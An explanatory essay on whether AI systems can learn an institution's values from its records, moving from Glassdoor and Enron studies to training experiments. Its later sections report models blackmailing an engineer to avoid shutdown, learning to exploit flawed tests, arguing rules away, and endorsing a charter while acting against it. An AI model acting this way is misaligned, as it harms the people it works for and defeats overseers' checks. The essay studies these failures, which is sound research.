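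Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 80% of whom think their managers are honest. If 3% of those employees write a positive review and 8% of the rest write a negative one, the site receives 240 positive reviews and 160 negative ones, and the firm scores 60%. At a second firm with 10,000 employees, only half think their managers are honest. The same review rates produce 150 positive and 400 negative reviews, for a score of 27%. Both scores are too low, but the first firm still ranks higher. Because the 2020 study compared ranks, a bias shared by all firms would have little effect on its results. A bias that differed between firms, for instance because one of them encouraged happy employees to post, could hide a real relationship.

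Glassdoor tries to limit such differences. It asks visitors to leave a review before they can read others, which draws in people with moderate opinions, and it allows each person one review per employer per year. Sull and colleagues also dropped the 0.1% of the data that came from months in which a company's ratings and number of reviews both jumped.

Even a perfect sample would measure employees' opinions of a firm rather than its conduct. Employees judge a firm against what they expect of it, so a company that talks constantly about integrity may teach its staff to notice small lapses. It could then behave better than its rivals and still get worse reviews. Some companies also adopt a value because they lack it. Deutsche Bank's statement, for example, described its values as a way to restore trust lost in the financial crisis. Either effect would weaken the correlation, so values statements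 could still influence how people behave. The study shows only that nobody can predict from a firm's list of values how its own employees will rate it.

### Values too general to learn much from

The lists would be hard to learn from even if firms lived up to them. Integrity appeared on 65% of them, collaboration on 53% and customer focus on 48%. The pharmaceutical supplier McKesson listed integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability, which could just as well be the values of a bank or a grocery store. The list doesn't show what McKesson would do if a hospital urgently needed a drug but had not paid its bills.

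A value's absence from a firm's published list is also hard to interpret. All the construction and health-care services companies in the study listed integrity, compared with fewer than 20% of internet companies, but few people would infer that most internet companies are indifferent to honesty. Netflix, for example, acknowledges that integrity matters but highlights the values that distinguish it from other firms.

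Some companies state more specific values. The consultancy McKinsey has an "obligation to dissent", and the biotechnology company Biogen asks staff to be open about what they do not know. An observer could check whether junior consultants contradict their seniors, so such a rule is a better starting point for a value learner than "respect".

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales had reached a similar result with different data in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They found that 85% of S&P 500 companies advertised values on their websites, and that doing so had no detectable connection with performance. They then used surveys in which the Great Place to Work Institute asked employees whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Firms whose employees rated managers higher on these questions performed better. An increase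 of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the firm's stock-market value relative to its assets.

The firms had applied to appear in a ranking of good employers, so the worst employers were probably missing. Working at a prosperous firm may also make employees think better of their managers. The survey's wording is useful to a value learner because an employee who says whether managers do what they say has compared policy with practice in many cases that no outsider saw.

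### Promises specific enough to check

When a company announces a stock buyback, it tells investors roughly how many of its own shares it intends to buy, and anyone can later count how many it bought. In *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach made this comparison for 450 US programmes announced between 1981 and 1990. Within three years, firms had bought on average 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced. Unlike the values lists, the announcements were therefore a fairly good guide to what firms did, although some firms bought hardly any shares.

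In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied why some large US corporations announced a programme around that time and then did not carry it out. They found that firms were more likely to do this when the chief executive had more power over the board, or when their leaders had ties to other companies that had done the same or had themselves left an earlier policy unimplemented.

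These patterns help identify whose standard it was. They suggest that executives sometimes knew they could satisfy investors with an announcement and had the power to avoid consequences for not following through. If firms had simply run short of cash, the chief executive's power over the board should have mattered less. A model trained on such a firm's press releases and accounts could detect the missing purchases. It would also need information about who held power in the boardroom to learn that the missing purchases bothered the owners and not the executives.

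### Complaints as a source of standards

Employees seldom describe their company in the words its website uses. Nearly 80,000 Glassdoor reviewers in the 2019 data discussed integrity, but fewer than 5,000 used the word. The rest made the point with phrases such as "cut corners", "swept problems under the rug" or "shady". Sull and colleagues built a dictionary of these expressions by hand and machine, because standard software classified them poorly.

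The vocabulary is valuable because employees apply it to specific cases. If a teller writes that her manager told her to open accounts customers had not asked for, a reader learns that the branch did this and that she thinks a bank should ask first. The word "integrity" on a poster conveys neither, and a log of new accounts would show only that the accounts exist.

Employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened more than 2 million accounts without customers' permission. A year before the scandal broke, the bank's annual report praised ethics, integrity and doing what is right for the customer, according to MIT Sloan's *3 common myths about work culture*. In the years before the scandal, employees who reviewed Wells Fargo were nearly twice as likely to discuss integrity as those who reviewed other large banks, and half as likely to discuss their bank's ethics in positive terms.

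Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40 of every 1,000 reviews at other banks mentioned integrity, 20 favourably and 20 critically. At Wells Fargo about 80 would have mentioned it, and if the favourable share was half as large, 20 of those would have been favourable and 60 critical. A developer who counted only positive comments would have seen nothing unusual, even though criticism was three times as common as at other banks.

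This comparison relied on hindsight, but Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang tested the idea more broadly in *Tone at the Bottom* (2022). They found that the text of Glassdoor reviews helped predict corporate misconduct in data they had not used to build their measures. Employees evidently know about breaches before regulators do and reveal some of what they know in their reviews.

Not every complaint expresses the institution's ideal. An employee who calls a manager unfair for checking expense claims is probably appealing to his own standard. A complaint is better evidence of the ideal when it defends somebody else's interest, or when the person making it has something to lose. The analyst's complaint at the Phoenix veterans' hospital met both conditions. Anonymous reviewers are more candid because they risk much less, but for the same reason a developer cannot judge their conviction by what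 they risked.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Some former Wells Fargo employees said the bank had fired them after they called its ethics hotline, and colleagues who knew of this had reason to keep quiet. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined hotline records from many US companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, probably because people report problems when they expect someone to act. A model that treated every hotline complaint as evidence against the firm would rank many companies in the wrong order, even though the many complaints on Glassdoor were a bad sign at Wells Fargo.

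### Looking for values in internal email

Few researchers can study a company's private messages, and many have relied on Enron's for two decades. The US energy company listed respect, integrity, communication and excellence as its values, and went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its debts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later published employees' emails as part of an investigation. In *The Enron Corpus* (2004), Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang counted 619,446 messages from 158 people, about 200,000 of which remained after they removed duplicates and other clutter.

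The Pile, a large public collection of training text released in 2020, includes this archive, so language models have been learning from it for years. The 158 people, many of them senior, were less than 1% of Enron's workforce, and much of what they wrote was about meetings, gas deals and lunch. A model trained on the emails would have learned how energy traders talk, but comparatively little about the accounting that ruined the company.

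Enron's official messages would also have misled a model trained on its emails. On 14 August 2001, the day the chief executive resigned, the chairman, Kenneth Lay, emailed all staff that he had "never felt better about the prospects for the company". A day later a vice president, Sherron Watkins, sent him an unsigned letter warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She wrote on paper, so that week's emails would probably have included his reassurance but not her warning.

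Watkins's letter, too, mixes principle with calculation. She objected that the accounts misrepresented Enron's business, but she also suggested that the company might unwind the deals quietly if outsiders were unlikely to find out. A learner could conclude from the letter that accounts should be honest, or that one should not get caught. Most people who know how auditors and shareholders regard hidden losses would choose the first reading, but that knowledge comes from outside the letter.

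Several researchers have searched the Enron emails for values or power. In *Automatic Text Analysis of Values in the Enron Email Dataset* (2010), Yingjie Zhou, Kenneth Fleischmann and William Wallace used a dictionary of words associated with human values to group employees by the values that appeared in their messages. This method identifies the topics people raise, but it can't be used to distinguish a sincere appeal to honesty from a polite one, and a memo from the chairman may score higher than a worried note from an accountant.

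Rank affects how much people reveal. Eric Gilbert showed in *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy* (2012) that wording alone often indicates whether an Enron email was going to a superior. "Thought you would" was typical of messages to someone senior, while "let's discuss" was typical of messages to equals and juniors. Employees also used fewer words about thinking and reasoning when they wrote to their bosses. A developer who wants to know why staff made a decision should therefore look first at what they told their colleagues.

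In a larger study, *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018), Sameer Srivastava, Amir Goldberg and colleagues used 10.24 million internal emails from a medium-sized technology company to measure how well employees fit in. They sorted words into categories such as swearing, negation and emotion, then compared the mix of categories in the emails each person sent and received. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed. Employees who had fitted in but then began to write differently from their colleagues often went on to resign.

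The measure shows whether a person writes like her colleagues, not what those colleagues care about, and it would work equally well in an honest company and a crooked one. In *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (2024), Richard Lu, Jennifer Chatman and colleagues combined emails with a survey of what employees valued and how they saw the company's culture. Employees who saw the culture as their colleagues did tended to write like them. Those whose own values matched the culture were less likely to leave voluntarily. So a person can learn to sound like a member of an organisation without sharing its values, and a language model that imitates a firm's messages is trained to do the same.

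Language models have made it easier to read such text at scale, but most tests measure simpler skills than identifying values. *EnronQA* (2025), by Michael Ryan and colleagues, contains 103,638 Enron emails and 528,304 questions with answers, and tests whether a model can find facts in someone's inbox, such as the date of a meeting. In *CultureBERT* (2023), Sebastian Koch and Stefan Pasch trained models to label what employee reviews revealed about a firm's culture, and the models agreed with human readers 17 to 30 percentage points more often than older methods did. The human readers saw only the reviews, so this agreement shows that a model understands what reviewers meant, but not whether the reviewers were right about the firm.

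### The same customer and three training sets

Suppose a bank with Wells Fargo's habits trains three copies of a model, each on a different kind of text. A customer has just turned down a credit card, and the branch is one account short of its weekly target.

The copy trained on values statements will repeat that the customer comes first. Those statements don't connect this principle with credit cards, targets or consent, so the copy's behaviour will depend on what it learned elsewhere. It might leave the customer alone, or open a no-fee card for her on the grounds that it is in her interest.

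The internal messages used to train the second copy contain many examples of this situation. They include managers' requests for the count every afternoon, the fields the system requires and colleagues' explanations of accounts that customers later disputed. If the copy predicts what an employee would usually do next, it will open the account. The messages also include objections from staff who thought this was wrong, but these are less common, and objections made in person are missing. Filters that remove disciplinary records would make objections rarer still. Whether the few that remain could influence the model more than the routine examples depends on how developers train it, as experiments with stated values and contrary conduct have begun to show.

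The copy trained on reviews is the most likely to identify the act as a breach, because former employees have described it that way. It may have learned little about how to run a branch, and it will overestimate how often things go wrong. It will also miss standards that everyone keeps. Tellers do not post reviews saying that their colleagues count the cash correctly, so a model that learned the bank's norms only from complaints might never learn this one.

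## Language models trained on a charter and on conduct that breaks it

A company's archive can contain both the standards it professes and many examples of staff ignoring them. Baines and colleagues built an artificial archive of this kind so they could control how much of each went into a language model's training data. They also knew what the standard required in every case, which nobody knows for a real hospital or bank.

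### The dispatcher's task

The models act as dispatchers in an invented shipping trade. Each task lists one or more voyages and the available crews, and the model assigns a crew to each voyage. It might follow either of two rules. Under the profit rule, it picks the crew with the lowest total quote, since the payment for the voyage is fixed.

The other rule is a charter that never mentions money. A crew qualifies if its skill at least equals the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last voyage, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank.

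In one training task, a five-day voyage needs three sailors and has a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, which makes 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins. None of the other four crews is skilled enough, and the cheapest of them, Uvara, costs 510. The dispatcher would choose Kest under either the charter or the profit rule, so the example doesn't show which one the dispatcher followed. If Kest's fee were 240 coins, its total would be 605, and the dispatcher would still choose Kest under the charter but would choose Uvara under the profit rule.

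### Three stages of training

The main experiment used a version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, that had received only general training. In midtraining, one copy learned to predict the text of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter. Another copy trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy trained only on ordinary text. The charter documents contained about 47.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), each used four times, for a total of 190 million. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text.

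The researchers then gave all the copies the same general training in following instructions, which taught them to answer as assistants but nothing about dispatching. Finally, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 dispatching tasks with answers. In the basic version, both rules gave the same answer to every task. In each of the other versions, the researchers replaced 164 tasks (2%) with ones where the rules disagreed, and the answers to these all followed the same rule.

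The test used new tasks in which the two rules required different crews. The table gives the share of choices that followed each rule. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | 90% charter, 7% profit | 13% charter, 82% profit | 92% charter, 5% profit |
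| Neither (control) | 37% charter, 55% profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 77% charter, 9% profit |
| Profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 0% charter, 62% profit | 38% charter, 46% profit |

When the examples fitted both rules, the documents determined which one the model followed. This is good news for a developer whose records are mostly cases where an institution's routine and stated policy agree. But 164 profit-seeking examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, only 8 percentage points above the control copy trained on the same examples. More documents barely helped, as a copy midtrained on a billion tokens about the charter still fell from 89% to 17%.

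The reverse also happened. In the copy midtrained on profit, 164 charter-following examples halved profit-seeking, from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues also call this a reversal, although the copy still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the crew the charter called for. In the control copy, the same examples raised charter-following from 37% to 77%. A few exemplary acts may therefore teach a model a lot, as long as the other examples don't contradict them.

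### Why so few examples were enough

The 2% figure is a little misleading because the other 98% of the examples gave no evidence about the dispatcher's motive. Every example that could distinguish the two rules favoured profit.

Suppose a learner considers only two explanations, that dispatchers follow the charter or that they seek profit. When the two rules select different crews, each explanation assigns a 95% chance to the crew its rule selects and 5% to the other. One profit-seeking choice then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and 164 such choices multiply them by 19 to the power of 164, or about 10 to the power of 210. No plausible initial confidence in the charter could outweigh that. Language models don't calculate odds in this way, but even an ideal learner with these two explanations would have switched to the profit explanation.

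People can also explain both the documents and the examples by supposing that dispatchers ought to follow the charter and sometimes fail. But fine-tuning treats every example as behaviour the developer wants, so it gives the model no basis for classing 164 of them as lapses. Ordinary imitation learning likewise assumes that the expert acts well.

Contrary examples can also have a large effect when good ones outnumber them. Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, in which a model trains on documents about how an AI system should behave and then on examples of that behaviour. With only good examples, the model Qwen2.5 acted harmfully in 6% of test scenarios. The rate was 31% with 2% bad examples and 67% with 20%, about the same as before any of this training. The documents still helped, since with 2% bad examples a copy trained without them acted harmfully in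 65% of scenarios. A newer model, Qwen3, changed more gradually and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

In another version of the dispatching experiment, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. The documents then lost most of their effect. The mixture in a real institution's records may be even less favourable to its ideals. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, three-quarters of the schedulers whom investigators questioned did not start from the date the patient wanted when booking appointments.

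### Endorsing the charter and choosing profit

The researchers also questioned the charter-midtrained copies in conversation. They gave the model a multiple-choice quiz on the charter and asked how it would choose a crew. They also asked about other settings, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the charter's rules would appear in its answers. Other questions put a rule in conflict with profit. In one, a fairness policy requires the next order to go to a supplier whose orders the buyer has twice cancelled, but another supplier is cheaper.

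The copy trained on 164 profit-seeking examples answered questions about the charter as well as the copy trained without them, and it was about as likely to favor rules over profit in its answers. But it followed the charter in 13% of dispatching tasks, compared with 90% for the other copy. A hospital that tested AI systems only by interviewing them about patient care could miss a difference like this.

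The pattern looks like that of an organisation that ignores its written policy, but it doesn't require any wish to deceive. The model learned how to talk about dispatching from the documents and how to fill in an assignment from the examples, and nothing in its training required its assignments to match what it said.

In a related test on a smaller model, reminding the model of the charter by name made no significant difference, but listing all the charter's rules in the prompt made the model follow it more. A developer who can already state the standard may therefore do better to supply it when the model is used, as other researchers have done with an organisation's decision weights.

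Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect on the model's choices. In this method the model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers used tasks where both rules chose the same crew, so the reward favoured neither motive. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about 8 percentage points over the control, and the model still chose profit in a small majority of cases. This experiment used a different model, Gemma 4, but the documents had a much larger effect on that model after ordinary fine-tuning.

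When the model could reason before choosing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that it had seen only in midtraining. It then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between what a model endorses and how it behaves after further training. They trained a model on documents that presented exploiting flawed tests as a useful way to help developers find the flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. When the researchers then rewarded it for exploiting flawed tests, it became more willing to do harm in unrelated situations, even more so than a model that had never seen the documents. Stating the view in the prompt during training largely prevented this. If the model had fully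 absorbed the view from the documents, learning to exploit tests should not have made it behave worse elsewhere.

The documents were more effective when they linked the exploits to ethical opinions previously unconnected to them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations but do not easily override old ones. The dispatchers' charter was new to the models, but any model already associates hospitals with much more than their mission statements.

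### Rules that nobody demonstrated

No set of examples covers every situation, so a system that works in an institution must apply standards it has never seen applied. To test whether models can do this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned them only on choices that followed the charter and never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents explained both rules, which were the limit on voyages per week and the preference for crews with more deferrals.

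The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On cases that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. A smaller model's rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The models evidently learned something from the documents but applied it unreliably.

Much of the benefit came from documents that worked through specific cases. In an experiment with a still smaller model and examples that fitted both rules, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with general descriptions, charter-following reached only 37%. Those descriptions were far more precise than most companies' values statements, so a list such as "integrity, respect, excellence" would probably help less.

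A second set of experiments used an invented programming language, Python 4, which requires, for example, two semicolons at the end of every line. The models were trained on documents about the whole language and then on programs that demonstrated four of its rules. They got better at those four but used four undemonstrated rules less often. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from about 75% of test questions to 50%. If institutions' records have the same effect, training a system on the parts of a policy that staff follow could make it less likely to follow the rest.

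### Examples that include reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had better results with documents. Its earlier research found that models given a goal in a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced its rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of test. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant declined in both sets of examples, so the reasons seem to have caused the larger drop.

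A much smaller set of examples worked equally well. In each, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. As a last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they believe.

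These findings are compatible with those of Baines and colleagues, because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents, whereas the profit-seeking examples contradicted them. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also found that models that knew the constitution better were less likely to blackmail. But the dispatchers' knowledge of the charter stopped predicting their choices once the contrary examples were added.

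A developer working with an institution's records might therefore favour those that explain decisions. A booking or a diagnosis code contains no explanation, while meeting minutes may record why staff turned down an easier option. The explanations could still be false, and a model would learn false ones as readily as true ones.

Documents that describe misconduct may be less dangerous than examples of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in different scenarios. Adding documents in which AI systems acted well and rejected the bad action for stated reasons cut bad choices from 45% to 9%. Adding documents in which AI systems acted badly raised the rate only to 51%. After the usual later training, the models trained on documents about good conduct made bad choices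 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without added documents.

The asymmetry may be partly due to the web text that all the models were trained on, which already contains many stories about dangerous machines. Removing most of the text about AI reduced bad choices to 31%, so the extra stories may have had little further effect. The study also differs from the dispatching experiment in too many ways for a direct comparison. But it suggests keeping investigation reports and complaints in the midtraining text, where they identify breaches as such, and checking the fine-tuning examples much more strictly.

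In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) cast doubt on whether reasons are enough. They taught a model a constitution through documents, examples and rewards, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking some of its rules. The model learned the forbidden behaviour nearly as well as a model without the constitution. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution.

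Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different justifications for the same rules, or none, and found that the justifications made little difference. These justifications differed in kind from Anthropic's, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. One constitution told the model to avoid harm because harm would undermine trust in American AI, which is an unusual reason not to hurt people. Anthropic's examples contained moral reasoning about particular dilemmas, and no later training rewarded behavior that went against it.

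It is sometimes right to argue that a rule does not apply, as it was for the customer-service agent who skipped the scripted empathy. A tester therefore has to judge whether the exception serves the rule's purpose before counting the argument as a failure.

### Whether reward can teach more than a price

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward is the wrong way to teach some norms. Training by reward influences a model only by making better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward is a number, so it can represent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it. A model that weighs penalties against gains will break the norm whenever the gain is large enough.

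Their example is an AI agent that handles someone's email and must keep the contents private while negotiating a deal. For a person who accepts this norm, closing the deal is no reason to reveal a private message, although a threat to someone's safety might be. Suppose training deducts 10 points for revealing a message. Under the formula for noisy rationality, an agent that would gain 8 points by revealing it will do so 12% of the time, and one that would gain 12 points will do so 88% of the time. A higher penalty only raises the gain at which the agent becomes likely to reveal the message.

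Some norms are meant to be weighed against other considerations. Baum and colleagues accept that a driver in a hurry may occasionally speed and pay the fine. An intensive-care unit likewise has to weigh one patient's need for a bed against another's. Falsifying a patient's chart to earn more money is different, because the money should not count as a reason to do it.

One objection is that developers also give models written rules. Baum and colleagues reply that training still determines what a model does with the text, so a model can be shown a rule without being governed by it. The dispatchers that quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew fit this reply well. But the argument does not cover fine-tuning on examples or documents. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training attaches no penalty to breaking a norm, so it does not turn the norm into something to trade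 off against other goals.

Even for training by reward, the argument does not fully support the paper's subtitle, that alignment training "cannot instill norms". Suppose the penalty exceeds every gain the agent meets in training. An agent that weighs the penalty against the gain will then behave the same as one that never considers revealing a message, and both will earn the same reward. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a true prohibition might emerge in the model, but argue that nothing in the reward favours it. This is a good reason not to rely on reward alone, but training on documents might still favour the prohibition, just as it determined whether models learned to follow the charter or pursue profit when the examples fitted both.

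In the main experiment by Baines and colleagues, the charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. They then varied this ratio. If a model had learned to weigh the charter against money, it should follow the charter less often as the cost rose. Charter-midtrained models did not do so if their examples had fitted both rules or had all favoured the charter. When 2% of the examples were profit-seeking, the models followed the charter much less often as the cost rose.

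So the same documents could lead a model to follow a rule regardless of cost, at least within the range tested, or to weigh it against money. The models learned from examples rather than rewards, so the result does not refute Baum and colleagues, but it does show that a small number of bad examples can turn a firm rule into one that a model will break for enough money.

A developer could apply a similar test to an institution's records by checking whether staff follow a norm less often when it is harder to follow. If they follow it just as often, they probably don't regard it as something they can give up for other goals. A decline is harder to interpret. Patients in crowded hospitals are less likely to receive treatment to prevent blood clots, but that does not mean the staff consider the treatment optional.

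### How far the dispatcher resembles a real institution

The midtraining documents imitate the paperwork of a real organisation, including incident reports, minutes, email threads, contracts and press releases. In one memo, auditors find that an operator assigned a voyage by registry rank before checking deferrals, and explain the correct decision. The documents are similar in form to those that buyers of company archives receive.

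The content is much tidier than a real archive's. Language models wrote the documents, and another model rejected any that misstated the rule or added other grounds for choosing a crew. About a fifth of the documents written for the charter and profit sets failed this review or other checks. In a real archive, some memos explain the policy correctly, others misunderstand it, and some managers argue against it. A model midtrained on such an archive might start with a weaker tendency to follow the charter than the one that 164 examples overturned.

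The fictional records are also accurate, so anyone who compares the crew's details with the charter can see a breach. But at Phoenix, staff recorded breaches as compliance. A dispatcher would do the same by lowering the recorded difficulty of a voyage so that a cheap, unskilled crew appears to qualify. The example would then seem to support the charter, and a developer who checked assignments against the rules would approve it.

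Real breaches sometimes leave traces, such as a complaint or a reprimand, that might help a model recognise them as lapses. Baines and colleagues included no such reactions in their fine-tuning examples. Most of their results come from a single training run for each condition, and they expect that leading AI companies have more effective methods.

The most important difference is that the charter is a stated policy, not an ideal. It loosely reflects the ideal that crews should share the work fairly, but its rules always determine the answer, and a model scores well on the tests by applying them literally. If a crew registered under a new name to reset its count of voyages for the year, the charter would give it the next voyage, although this would defeat the purpose of counting. A model that had learned the ideal would object. The experiment contains no such case, so even the 90% result shows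 only that a model can learn a policy from documents.

The control copy's improvement from 37% to 77% still suggests an approach a developer could try. At Phoenix, the few good examples could come from the minority of schedulers who followed the rule, and be used alongside routine cases in which the patient's date and the next free slot happened to match. The developer would first have to find those schedulers, but the booking system recorded a desired date for every patient without showing who had chosen it.

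## A court's judgments and a bank's loan decisions as evidence of policy

Few real institutions have rules as complete as the dispatchers' charter. A developer may have only a vague statement of principle and thousands of past decisions. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) use such decisions to estimate an organisation's decision policy, meaning the weight it in effect gives to each feature of a case. They then check whether a language model deciding the same cases gives the features similar weights. They tried this on a human-rights court's judgments and on data from a German bank.

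### Turning decisions into weights

Their method comes from the lens model, which psychologists have long used to study expert judgment. It treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, the observable features of a case. For yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression finds the weights that best predict what the decision-maker did:

log odds of a yes = b₀ + b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + ...

Suppose a bank considers whether an applicant has a steady job, owns a home and has savings, and the regression gives these cues weights of 2, 0 and 1. A steady job then multiplies the odds of a loan by e² ≈ 7.4, savings multiply them by about 2.7, and owning a home makes no difference. The constant b₀ sets how willing the bank is to lend to someone with none of the three. Weller and Barkett use a version called ridge regression, which shrinks large weights so that a few unusual cases do not produce extreme ones.

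They fit the same regression to the language model's decisions and compare the two sets of weights by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = sum of the products of matching weights ÷ (length of one set × length of the other)

The length of a set is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the model tends to count in favour the factors that the organisation counts against.

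| Model's weights | Sum of products with the bank's (2, 1, 0) | Product of lengths | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 | √5 × √1.25 = 2.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | √5 × √5 = 5 | 0.4 |

The first model gets a perfect score even though a steady job multiplies its odds of lending by only 2.7, so it applies the bank's priorities less consistently than the bank does. The cosine also omits b₀, so a model that rejects nearly every applicant could score 1.0. As with the intensive-care unit's treatments, the weights reflect biases and pressures as well as aims.

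### A thousand fair-trial decisions

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the convention guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 of the court's Article 6 cases, and the court had found a violation in half of them. The language model GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, on matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases.

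The cosines ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Three models scored above 0.82 and four scored near or below zero. Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted a model's score. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts.

The researchers next told the models which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose by 0.91, to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 0.68, to about 0.63. Models that had started close to the court hardly changed. In another version, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku improved about as much as before, but Grok 4.1 Fast's cosine, which had been 0.84 without help, fell by 0.35.

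So a model can adopt a court's priorities from a short description, if somebody has already extracted them. But the description is rough. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression on the court's own decisions ranks them correctly only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what influenced the judges must lie outside the 45 features or in combinations of them, and a high cosine shows agreement only on the part the regression captured. GPT-5.4-mini may also have benefited from having coded the cases, though Grok, from another company, scored almost the same.

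### Loans, sex and foreign workers

The second study used the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features and labels each borrower a good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's past decisions. They compared five models on 600 cases, half labeled good and half bad.

The models' cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and they agreed with the labels 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the regression. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good. That difference would matter a great deal to applicants, but the two models' agreement with the labels differed by only about 4 percentage points and their cosines by 0.06. Stating the bank's weights moved every model towards them, but no model's cosine rose above 0.21.

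The dataset includes features whose use anti-discrimination law now restricts. Personal status and sex, which are a single item, had a relative weight of 0.16 in the bank's estimated policy, the same as housing. Foreign-worker status had a weight of 0.13. The table shows the models' average weights before and after they were shown the bank's weights.

| Feature | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
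| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Length of the loan | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Amount of the loan | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Personal status and sex | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign-worker status | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The models adopted the ordinary financial cues but not the protected ones. Weller and Barkett think the models may have learned that sex and nationality should not decide who gets a loan. They also consider that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, ethical or not, and that the task may be too hard for them. One could compare sex with housing, which mattered as much in the bank's policy. If the models ignored both, their resistance would have little to do with discrimination. The weights are also relative, so giving more weight to the checking account leaves less for everything else.

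Asking the models would not have revealed these weights. Claude Haiku labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the feature had little effect on its decisions.

The data have a more basic problem. Ulrike Grömping traced their origin in *South German Credit Data* (2019) and found that they describe loans a bank had already granted between 1973 and 1975. "Good" means that the borrower kept to the contract, so the estimated weights show which borrowers repaid, not how loan officers chose them. If men and women repaid at different rates, sex would receive a weight even if loan officers had ignored it.

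Grömping also found errors in the published list of codes. The list reverses the foreign-worker codes, which makes 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appear to be foreign workers. One personal-status code covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so nobody can tell the sex of those borrowers. The models' tendency not to use these labels is still evidence about the models. But nobody can determine from the data whether the bank discriminated, and a developer who aligned a model with the data would be training it to forecast repayment while calling the result a lending policy.

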